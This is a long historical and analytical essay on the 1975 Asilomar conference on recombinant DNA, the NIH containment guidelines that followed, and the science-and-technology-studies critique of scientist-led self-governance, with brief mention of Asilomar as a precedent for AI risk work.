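# The critique of the "Asilomar model" from science and technology studies, and its application to AI

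## What happened at Asilomar in 1975 and why it is held up as a model

The Asilomar model is a way of governing a risky technology in which the researchers who develop it pause, meet, define its risks and propose the rules. The name comes from a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, where molecular biologists met in February 1975 to agree safety rules for recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) calls the meeting a touchstone that people invoke whenever a powerful technology arrives, from gene editing to artificial intelligence (AI). The model's best-known critics work in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the meeting let scientists decide in private which questions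 the public could later debate.

### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

The concerns that led to Asilomar began with SV40, a virus that can insert its DNA into the chromosomes of a cell it infects. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use it to carry foreign genes into mammalian cells. He explained in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that he expected any DNA attached to the virus to go in with it, so his group spliced in three genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. But SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and contaminated polio vaccine had already exposed large numbers of people to it.

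The fullest chronology of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its rules. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Berg's, described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that if *E. coli* containing the hybrid escaped, the bacteria might settle in human intestines, carrying a tumour virus's genes. Berg consulted colleagues, found he could not rule out the danger, and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid into bacteria. He also organised a first, much less famous Asilomar meeting in January 1973, where about 100 scientists reviewed the hazards of tumour viruses and found no evidence that any known tumour virus had caused human cancer.

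Meanwhile the technique had become far easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that allow any two pieces cut this way to join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those who had not yet gone home voted to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the problem. They also agreed to publish the letter.

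The Academy turned to Berg, whose group met for a single day in April 1974. Its answer appeared that July as an open letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to join a voluntary moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on two kinds of experiment:

- making plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have;
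- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

The letter's signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged how little they knew, writing of "potential rather than demonstrated risk," and accepted that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

### The meeting

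Most accounts put attendance at between 140 and 150. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, written for the Academy by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives a total of 155: 83 people from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Apart from the reporters, nearly all were molecular biologists, with a handful of lawyers. Berg controlled the final invitation list. The reporters could attend everything on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended.

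According to Fredrickson, technical talks took up most of the first three days. David Baltimore of MIT opened by telling the participants that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Working groups then presented draft rules, which many in the audience disliked. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the kind of restrictions being proposed. The most fruitful idea, breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, came in a session led by the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and drafted a design by morning.

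On the last evening, the lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation to the scientists, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. This seems to have focused the scientists' attention. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants argued over it until lunch. Berg had hoped to avoid formal votes but called several. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. In the final show of hands, only four or five people opposed the statement, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

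*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most research should resume behind barriers matched to its estimated risk. It recommended starting with strict barriers and adjusting them as knowledge improved. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

### How containment worked

The new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference closed, then spent sixteen months turning it into detailed guidelines, which the agency released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

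The guidelines relied on containment, meaning physical and biological barriers that keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good microbiological practice. P2 added a few precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets, and P3 put the whole laboratory under negative air pressure so that air would flow in and not out. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, like the precautions used for the deadliest known germs.

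Biological containment had three levels, named EK after K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 was K-12 itself, which rarely colonises the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to disable the strain genetically until only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system whose safety researchers had also confirmed by feeding it to animals.

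Each experiment needed one level of each kind, so that if one barrier failed, the other would remain. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, Singer (1977) explained how to match the levels to the experiment. For example, the guidelines required P3 and EK2 for a "shotgun" experiment in which a researcher cut up all of a bird's DNA and inserted the fragments at random into *E. coli*. Biologists worried that an unknown harmful gene might be inserted along with the rest. If the researcher instead started with a single fragment that was at least 99 per cent pure and demonstrably free of harmful genes, they could lower one of the two barriers by one level.

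| DNA going into *E. coli* | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primate, shotgun | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Bird, shotgun | P3 with EK2 |
| Bird, purified and harmless | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Plant, shotgun, no known toxin or pathogen | P2 with EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes, or viruses hidden among them, seemed most likely to work in humans. In practice, anyone working with random primate fragments had to find one of the few P4 facilities, because as of January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. The guidelines also prohibited some work for the time being, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

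### The case for the model

Berg's defence starts with his point, made in 2008, that scientists raised the alarm, not the politicians, religious groups or journalists one might have expected. The chronology supports this. Pollack, Singer and Söll had no official duty to look for hazards, and several signatories of the 1974 letter were asking for a halt to work in their own field. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) credited the conference with opening an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy.

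The most careful sympathetic assessment by an outsider is Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Grace found that researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, though nobody could enforce it and some thought it misguided. Researchers had a financial reason to follow the later guidelines, because the NIH funded most of the research. Companies had no such obligation but followed them anyway.

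Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the conference worked because it stuck to scientific questions. The organisers deliberately kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. Microbiologists can test whether a weakened bacterium survives in the gut, and the results can persuade people who disagree, but no experiment can settle whether parents should be allowed to choose their children's genes. The STS critics object to this narrowing, while the defenders regard it as the reason the participants reached any agreement.

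The narrow focus also made the rules easy to revise. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth concluded that K-12 would not become an epidemic pathogen, and the NIH began to loosen the restrictions in earnest at the end of 1978. By 2015, Grace noted, they placed few constraints on research. Defenders doubt that a statute would have been as easy to change.

One aim at Asilomar was to avoid a statute, and this succeeded only in part. None of the federal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research and then created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The National Library of Medicine's history is therefore mistaken in stating that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, traces how similar local rules developed around Boston and argues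 that they enabled the biotechnology industry there to operate. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. If Scheffler is right, outside regulation was less of a threat to the science than the people at Asilomar feared.

It is also hard to say how much danger the conference averted, because the feared organisms never turned up. Grace concludes that the hazards were "close to non-existent", which leaves the precautions untested. In her thought experiment, organisms escape about once a month and safety rules halve the odds of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the rules halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. The disabled *E. coli* also turned out to be hardier than its designers had believed. The clearest lasting benefit was that biochemists who had moved into microbiology without learning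 to handle germs finally had to learn.

Grace does not think the decision-making was especially good. Berg and Singer both observed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and worry about other people's. A small committee controlled the final text, and many participants badly wanted to keep regulators out. Grace studied Asilomar mainly to see whether it could serve as a precedent for work on AI risk. She found that both involved new, complicated dangers with little chance to learn from mistakes. But the biologists were led by many of their field's most eminent figures and were dealing with experiments already under way, while AI safety researchers in 2015 were mostly preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away.

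### The format travels

Scientists in other fields later followed Asilomar's example. Synthetic biologists, who design organisms from DNA parts, cited the 1975 meeting when they debated rules for themselves at a conference in Berkeley in 2006. In March 2010, researchers interested in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, met at Asilomar to discuss guidelines for their experiments. The closest copy concerned germline editing, which makes inheritable changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos. Berg and Baltimore both joined a small meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015 that led to a public call to hold off on clinical use, and Baltimore chaired an international summit on gene editing in Washington that December.

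By then veterans of 1975 had already said that the format might not work elsewhere. According to the historian Soraya de Chadarevian, the consensus at a twenty-fifth anniversary meeting in February 2000 was that Asilomar had depended on unique conditions and could not simply be repeated for genetically modified organisms, gene therapy or stem cells. Berg said the same in an interview at the time. One of those conditions was that the field was small in 1975, and the astronomer Martin Rees suggested to Grace that competition and commercial pressure have since grown. The subject matter had also changed. An opinion piece excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) argued that embryo editing had virtually erased the line between basic research and clinical use, and that a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested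 and unrepresentative to settle the questions that followed.

People who treat Asilomar as a model do not agree on what they are copying. In February 2025 more than 300 people gathered there for a fiftieth-anniversary summit, and the historian Luis Campos, one of its organisers, told them that there are three rival stories about 1975. Cernea Clark reports all three. In Berg's, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In another, the whole affair disrupted research for no good reason. Watson came to a similar view early on, and Chadarevian quotes a harsher version in which the conference was "an exercise in the theater of the absurd".

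The last story, which dates from the conference itself, is that an elite shut other people out to escape oversight. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Its signatories, who included working molecular biologists, wrote that their profession could not regulate this technology wisely on its own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

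## The argument of Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha

Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha published *CRISPR Democracy* in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in autumn 2015. It turned the complaint in the Science for the People letter, written forty years earlier, into a general argument about science and democracy. Jasanoff is a professor of STS at the Harvard Kennedy School, Hurlbut teaches the ethics of bioscience at Arizona State University, and Saha is a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. When the paper appeared, the US National Academies were planning the Washington summit on gene editing and citing Asilomar as a precedent. CRISPR-Cas9, the method in the title, can cut and change DNA at almost any chosen point, more cheaply and precisely than the techniques of 1975.

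### From a safety question to a duty to defer

In his 2008 defence of the conference, Berg wrote that it had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health." Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha reject two assumptions they find in this: that geneticists have a right to go as far as they can, and that the only good reason to stop them is a hazard that scientists can define.

To explain how these assumptions came to look like common sense, they start with framing, which means choosing, before debate starts, which questions and risks count. Scientists narrow the question to the risks they know best. In 1975 that meant asking whether an engineered bacterium could escape and make people ill. Microbiologists are the right people to answer that, so everyone else has to defer to them. When other people later raise different worries, such as who will own the technology or whether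 anyone should use it at all, these fall outside the agreed question, and scientists tend to attribute them to ignorance and recommend more education.

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha reply that studies of technical controversies have repeatedly shown that opponents usually differ from experts about how to live well with a technology, and that misunderstanding has little to do with it. They name no study at that point, and the claim is a sweeping generalisation. Their last point, and the one they care about most, is that a society that treats objections as ignorance loses the freedom to decide which kinds of progress it wants, including the freedom to turn one down.

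This argument is about who chose the question, so it would hold even if the scientists were honest and right about the bacteria. So the fact that the feared organisms never appeared does not refute it.

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha call the simplified success story "Asilomar-in-memory", to distinguish it from what happened in 1975. They therefore make two claims, one about the meeting and one about its use as a precedent, and the second could be true even if the first is weak. Berg and his colleagues may have had good reasons to stick to bacteria, but the National Academies would still have needed their own reasons for taking a similar approach to inheritable changes in humans.

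### Futures, distribution, trust and provisionality

Four themes organise the rest of the essay. The first is whose vision of the future counts. Technologies change what people regard as a normal life, much as laws do. Prenatal testing allowed parents to avoid having a seriously ill child, but disability groups feared that others would come to see their members as accidents who should never have been born. No safety test would detect that effect. The authors think Asilomar was a moment for considering such things, and they list what its agenda left out:

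- biosecurity and ethics;
- the deliberate release of modified organisms;
- ownership, meaning patents and other intellectual property;
- the move from laboratory to industrial scale;
- the effects on farmers, consumers, crop diversity and food supply.

Some of the gaps were in expertise. Fredrickson records that Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who took part, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat to the others. The essay is right that nobody came from the developing world, but it understates the number of Europeans. It mentions only "a sprinkling", while the participant list that Fredrickson prints has more than 35 scientists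 from European institutions.

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha use insulin as their example of unfair distribution. Genentech's recombinant insulin was the first big medical product of the technology, and 35 years later some Americans still could not afford it. They write that scientists acknowledge such unfairness but treat it as somebody else's job. A meeting of molecular biologists in 1975 could probably have done little about American drug prices. Their argument is better supported by the fact that later institutions did not address the problem either. The NIH can require that patents on work it has funded be licensed to others, but as of 2015 it had never used this power.

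The third theme is trust, which the National Academies believed Asilomar had secured. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha quote Senator Edward Kennedy, who said of the scientists that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." A fuller version of the quotation appears in the slides of a later talk by Hurlbut, *Principles for Moving Forward, Lessons from Looking Back*, where Kennedy adds that the matters under discussion went far beyond the scientists' technical competence. "In private" is a little unfair, since reporters were in the room, but the public had no say in the result, partly by design. *Trust in Science* (2017) quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

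Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha show that biologists had to keep adding new layers of oversight after Asilomar, so the meeting had not settled the matter of trust. For example, when the Human Genome Project began, its first director, James Watson, set aside money to study its ethical, legal and social implications. He explained that a delay might have led people to call him "a closet eugenicist".

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha use "provisionality" to mean that nobody can see at the start where a technology will lead, so a society should keep revisiting its early decisions. They favour a scheme from a 1996 report by the National Research Council, in which public deliberation can change the questions that experts analyse, and the new analysis then feeds further deliberation. They also argue that a society must be able to refuse a technology. Their example is a 2011 report by the German Ethics Council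 on preimplantation genetic diagnosis, the testing of embryos before a doctor transfers them to the womb. Eleven members opposed allowing it under any circumstances. Thirteen would allow it under strict conditions, and the German parliament sided with them. The minority wrote that an enlightened relationship to technology includes "the decision not to use it if it violates fundamental norms or rights". Although the minority lost, refusal had been a real option throughout. The example is slightly awkward for Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, since the council is itself an appointed body of experts. It suggests that experts can hold a broad debate if their brief allows it.

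### Why a moratorium was not enough

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha set out their position in a *Guardian* article of April 2015, which the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery reposted. The Napa group had just called in *Science* for a hold on clinical germline editing, and had also proposed expert forums, transparent research and a globally representative group to recommend policy. The three do not oppose moratoria in general, but they objected to what this plan left out, writing that a moratorium with no provision for continuing public debate "narrows our understanding of risks and bypasses democracy."

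Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha particularly disliked the proposed sequence, in which researchers would learn more, experts would educate the public, and an informed discussion would follow. They argued that technical knowledge of CRISPR cannot settle whether parents and citizens should edit their present genetic preferences into all their descendants. An effective moratorium would therefore need public deliberation that continued after the moratorium ended and could go beyond the topics experts thought reasonable.

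The article also gives an example of an omission from 1975 that caused trouble in 2012, when a Dutch researcher with NIH funding sought to publish work on an H5N1 flu virus that he had made capable of causing a pandemic. In several rounds of review, peer reviewers had essentially failed to ask whether anyone should do the research at all.

Others who share much of this critique are more critical of moratoria. Taylor and Dewsbury (2019), in *Barriers to inclusive deliberation and democratic governance of genetic technologies*, see the 2015 call as another exercise of scientific authority, because scientists alone decided on the halt. People with life-threatening genetic diseases, who had the most to lose from a delay, joined the discussion only afterwards.

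### Hurlbut on science that leads and law that lags

Hurlbut has developed the historical side of the argument alone. His 2015 chapter *Remembering the Future*, on science, law and the legacy of Asilomar, appeared in *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a book Jasanoff edited with Sang-Hyun Kim about "sociotechnical imaginaries". These are shared pictures of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to deliver. Hurlbut is troubled by the picture in which scientists see what is coming while law and ethics trail behind or, in the words of one of his slides, "Science races ahead" and society "lags behind".

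Hurlbut thinks this description changes what people do. If people assume law can only react, they don't ask legislators to decide anything until a technology exists, and by then its developers have largely settled what it is for. The slides quote someone who called it naive to think that germline editing would not happen. Hurlbut calls this a "self fulfilling prophecy".

In *Limits of Responsibility*, an essay for the *Hastings Center Report*, Hurlbut (2015) discussed the Napa group, whose members described themselves as "interested stakeholders" and declared an ethical discussion urgent because CRISPR had made germline editing plausible. Taylor and Dewsbury quote Hurlbut, writing that year, as saying that the Asilomar story celebrates a public role "of dependence", in which people learn passively from scientists what is at stake and when they are entitled to react. They also draw on Hurlbut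 to describe a paradox in which the organisers of 1975 imagined a public that could only react and, by excluding it, left it no other role.

In *Taking responsibility*, written for *Science* on the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) also argues that self-regulation on the Asilomar model may win acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. This fits the 1970s poorly, because there was little acquiescence to begin with. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations after the conference, with bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research through the courts. Hurlbut's sequence fits genetically modified crops better, since the worst conflict over them came decades after the conference.

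### A lawyer's objections in 1978

Much of this critique predates the work of its best-known proponents. Roger Dworkin, the law professor whose talk on liability had alarmed the participants, published his assessment, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, three years after the meeting (Dworkin, 1978). He recalled that for the first three days, until Wednesday night, the chair ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order. By his count, scientists outnumbered policy experts by about 35 to one. The only policy point he heard repeatedly was that scientists must avoid outside control.

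He compared the conference to a New England town meeting of the seventeenth or eighteenth century, where the townspeople ratified what the selectmen proposed. On the last morning, with a noon deadline for the whole 2,500-word statement, people proposed amendments too fast for others to write them down. Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Dworkin thought the group appeared to agree only because the strongest opponents had stayed away, and he suspected they had done so to avoid lending the result their moral authority.

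Two of his objections closely anticipate *CRISPR Democracy*. He wrote that decisions about scientific matters are social decisions, and that scientists have neither the training nor the inclination to weigh the economics and ethics involved. He also argued that the conference came too late. The technique already existed and people were excited about it, so the question of whether anyone should do the research at all "never surfaced at Asilomar". He compared scientists who regulate themselves to foxes guarding a chicken coop, but his concern was that even if they regulated fairly, as they might well do, they could never disprove a charge of unfairness.

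Dworkin was also sympathetic to the organisers. They had halted their own work, invited their opponents and let the press in, and he doubted that any of them had gained by it. He thought it unfair to blame six scientists for failing to involve the public properly when nobody in history had worked out how. His main complaint was that the meeting could not bind anyone, and public participation, which is central to the later critique, concerned him less. He wanted new institutions that could anticipate problems and also restrain the government, which he considered the most likely abuser of science.

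### Did the exclusions cause the fight over modified crops?

The main historical evidence in *CRISPR Democracy* is the long conflict over genetically modified crops. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, governments restricted imports of American crops, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha see these events as citizens around the world reopening the matters that Asilomar had excluded.

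The excluded topics closely match the later disputes, and the two are plausibly linked. The *Guardian* article describes how, a few years after the meeting, scientists on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee tried to end the ban on releasing modified organisms without asking for an environmental impact assessment, because they considered the issue purely technical. When American regulators later approved releases with little public notice, activists had to sue to make them comply with existing law.

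But the 1975 meeting also excluded the public from decisions about medicine, and Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha concede that biomedicine won more political acceptance than crops did. If that exclusion were the main cause of the conflict over crops, recombinant drugs should have met similar resistance. An obvious difference is that diabetics can see the benefit of recombinant insulin, while shoppers gain little from a crop that makes farming easier.

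Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha say the debates were most intense outside the United States. The exclusion of the public from Asilomar does not easily explain this difference either, because it applied to Americans and Europeans alike. Scholars in Jasanoff's own tradition have instead traced the split between the European Union and the United States over modified organisms to differences in political culture, as Matthew Paskins notes in a 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science.

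Other people also made decisions between Asilomar and the conflict over genetically engineered crops. The Reagan administration chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and not to regulate the process itself. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha regard this as a consequence of how Asilomar had framed the risks. It may have been, but officials were free to choose differently. The crop conflict shows that the questions Asilomar left off its agenda persisted, but it is much weaker evidence that a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented the conflict.

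Taylor and Dewsbury studied a smaller case that shows the mechanism more clearly, a plan by the British company Oxitec to release modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys to control disease. Residents asked about effects on the ecosystem, but also about Oxitec's profit motive and whether their views could change anything. The US Food and Drug Administration received 2,641 comments, most of them hostile, and supported the trial in August 2016. In a non-binding vote that November, 58 per cent of voters across the Keys backed the release, but 65 per cent of those in the proposed release area opposed it. The local authority dropped the trial.

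This is the pattern the critics describe, in which experts certify that something is safe and people then object on other grounds. It also shows how hard it is to find out what the public wants. At two town meetings 45 residents spoke, and only one, a scientist, explicitly supported the trial. Voters across the Keys nevertheless backed it, but the overall result did not reflect the opposition of the people who were going to live with the mosquitoes.

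### Would a wider agenda have prevented agreement?

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting of 2025 offers a rough test of Berg and Baltimore's view that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), an article on the science and society blog Making Science Public, compares the two meetings. The later one drew people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and members of indigenous organisations, and split into five themes, from bioweapons to the future of biotechnology in general. It produced 27 "entreaties", each written by a subset of the participants and requiring the support of only 10 per cent of the meeting.

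In 1975 the participants made promises about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty is a request for someone else to act, so it gives regulators nothing comparable to adopt. Making Science Public welcomes the honesty about disagreement but concludes that the 2025 meeting put off responsibility. Even then, the public appeared mostly as an audience or as people to consult later.

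This gives the defenders some support, though the two meetings differed in more than their agendas. In 1975 the participants had a moratorium to lift, experiments waiting at home and a funding agency ready to act on their decisions. Nobody in 2025 faced that kind of pressure, and a threshold of 10 per cent does little to encourage compromise. Dworkin's account also suggests that the absence of dissenters and the noon deadline did much to produce the 1975 agreement.

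The biologists could have agreed on containment in February 1975 and left patents, crops and human genetic engineering to another body with a wider membership and real authority. The critics' complaint is strongest when applied to the lack of such a body, and defending the meeting's narrow agenda does not answer it.

### How far outsiders corrected the exclusion

Defenders can also reply that democracy caught up quickly. Within two years, politicians were involved at every level. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts how the New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, which Governor Hugh Carey vetoed in the summer of 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists such as Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter. Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a national commission for biology like the ones that regulated atomic energy. It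 died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other. By then Berg was telling a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the magazine *Distillations*.

The federal advisory committee also changed when Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, ordered the NIH to add several non-scientists to it. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and others protested because they feared that laypeople would not understand the science. *CRISPR Democracy* dismisses the new members as a token presence and doubts that they affected policy.

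That verdict seems too harsh given what the committee did next. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021), the committee agreed in the early 1980s to review in public any proposal to put DNA into human beings. It wrote guidelines for such research in 1984 and 1985 and commented on deliberate changes to the germline. So within about ten years of Asilomar, a public body had taken up human genetic engineering, one of the subjects the organisers had kept off the agenda. *Governing with public engagement* (2024) counts transparency, with opportunities for public review, among the lasting precedents set by the guidelines and committees that followed Asilomar.

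So the claim that the meeting took away society's freedom to decide is exaggerated. But most of the corrections came from outside the Asilomar model, and prominent scientists fought several of them. The corrections were also uneven, because human gene transfer got a public forum early while engineered crops reached the fields with little debate. In 2019 the NIH abolished the committee that had provided that forum, when CRISPR had already made germline editing a practical question.

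## The proposed alternative: a global observatory and wider deliberation

By the time the NIH abolished its committee, Jasanoff and Hurlbut had suggested a different sort of forum, an international body to widen the debate on gene editing. *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing* (Jasanoff and Hurlbut, 2018) appeared in *Nature* on 21 March 2018, seven months after scientists reported using CRISPR to correct a mutation in viable human embryos. It argued that the public had hardly reviewed most uses of the technique, and that even well-meant research could lead to a future that humanity "has not assented to and might not want." Others had similar ideas. *As CRISPR–Cas adoption soars, summit calls for genome editing oversight* (Smalley, 2018) reported that European biotechnology researchers launched an association for responsible genome editing two days after the *Nature* article appeared.

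### A forum that gives no advice

The proposal grew out of a meeting at Harvard in April 2017, according to the observatory's profile at the Paris Peace Forum. Two companion papers followed in *Trends in Biotechnology* in the summer of 2018, both under the title *Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory*. Their 27 authors included the geneticist George Church, the philosopher Anthony Appiah and people from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Council of Europe. Hurlbut, Jasanoff and colleagues (2018) set out the reasoning, and Saha, Hurlbut and colleagues (2018) described the institution.

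The organisers of the 2015 Washington summit declared that clinical germline editing would be irresponsible without a "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Hurlbut and colleagues pointed out that countries don't begin with the same question. Germany starts from a constitutional commitment to human dignity, and Canadian law aims to protect the integrity of the human genome, while the US Food and Drug Administration may consider only safety and efficacy. So if everyone agreed that a treatment was safe and effective, the American regulator would be satisfied, but Germany would still have to decide whether the treatment respected human dignity. Hurlbut and colleagues wanted people to agree on what is at stake before arguing about particular uses. They called the attitude this requires a "cosmopolitan ethic", which means, at a minimum, that everyone taking part accepts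 that there may be more than one valid way to analyse the problem.

Saha and colleagues gave the observatory three jobs:

- to collect and publish the ethical and policy responses to genome editing from around the world, which nobody had yet done comprehensively;
- to analyse how ideas are developing, and where they conflict or agree;
- to hold regular discussions, especially on neglected questions and with people whom existing bodies rarely hear.

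They wanted participants from the global South as well as the North, and from religion, law, philosophy and disability studies as well as biology. They left open who counts as an expert, because they thought people reasonably disagree about that too.

The observatory would not recommend policies or try to produce a consensus itself, because Saha and colleagues wanted to avoid the narrowing of the question that *CRISPR Democracy* had criticised. For example, if people treat germline editing as a small addition to existing medicine, its eugenic implications look too remote to worry about. A committee that must deliver a recommendation is under pressure to narrow the question in this way.

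The observatory would return to the same subjects at intervals, and participants could change the questions as they went. An expert summit, by contrast, lasts a few days and usually ends with a statement of what should happen. A typical public consultation includes more people, but it happens once, and the body that commissions it picks the question. The observatory's process is close to the one that the National Research Council proposed in 1996 and *CRISPR Democracy* recommended, except that the council's was meant for agencies with decisions to make.

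### The dispute over the academies' commission

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had altered the CCR5 gene to try to protect them from HIV, which their father carried. A few days later he spoke at the second international summit on genome editing, in Hong Kong. Baltimore, who had helped to run Asilomar in 1975 and was now chairing the summit's organising committee, condemned the experiment there and said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

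The committee nevertheless concluded that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts. In 2019 the American academies and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission to work one out.

In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha called the commission premature and objected that a single body convened by scientific academies would set the agenda for countries with very different approaches to regulation. They wanted scientists to keep examining their own practices together with scholars from other fields and representatives of the public. Jasanoff and Hurlbut also co-wrote a blunter opinion article, *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* (Scientific American, January 2020). It argued that planning a pathway "prejudges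 the issue" because it lets a small committee set the conditions for going ahead before anyone has settled whether to go ahead at all.

This is a little unfair to the commission. Inside Precision Medicine's *U.S. Academies, U.K. Royal Society Launch Commission to Develop Germline Editing Framework* reported that the framework was to apply only if society came to accept heritable editing, so formally the answer could still be no. The critics' point is stronger as a complaint about effort, because the commission worked on how to proceed while nobody with comparable resources was working on whether to. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Regulation* notes that no deliberation with a majority of non-scientists has had anything close to the money and labour that went into the summits. Even so, the observatory's supporters did not all agree. In *Heritable human genome editing*, Mills (2020),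 who had signed both companion papers, called the commission's finished report a worthy contribution.

The *Scientific American* article also asked scientists to declare a moratorium on germline editing research. That went further than a 2019 call in *Nature* by several scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, to halt heritable uses but let laboratory research continue.

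### What the observatory has done

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing opened in September 2020 with two days of online meetings. Jasanoff writes in *Ethics First* that the pandemic stopped the founders from meeting in Berlin that spring as planned, and that a grant from the John Templeton Foundation then let them start on a larger scale. Participants compared how legal systems define and protect the human, how the public gets into debates about biotechnology, and where existing ethics bodies fall short, according to the programme for *Genome Editing and Human Dignity* (Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, 2020).

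Speakers from the WHO and the Council of Europe later joined a retrospective at Harvard in May 2022, *In Search of Limits in the Age of Genome Editing*, and an evening discussion in London in March 2023, *Toward Inclusion*. The London discussion took place near the academies' third summit, during the same week.

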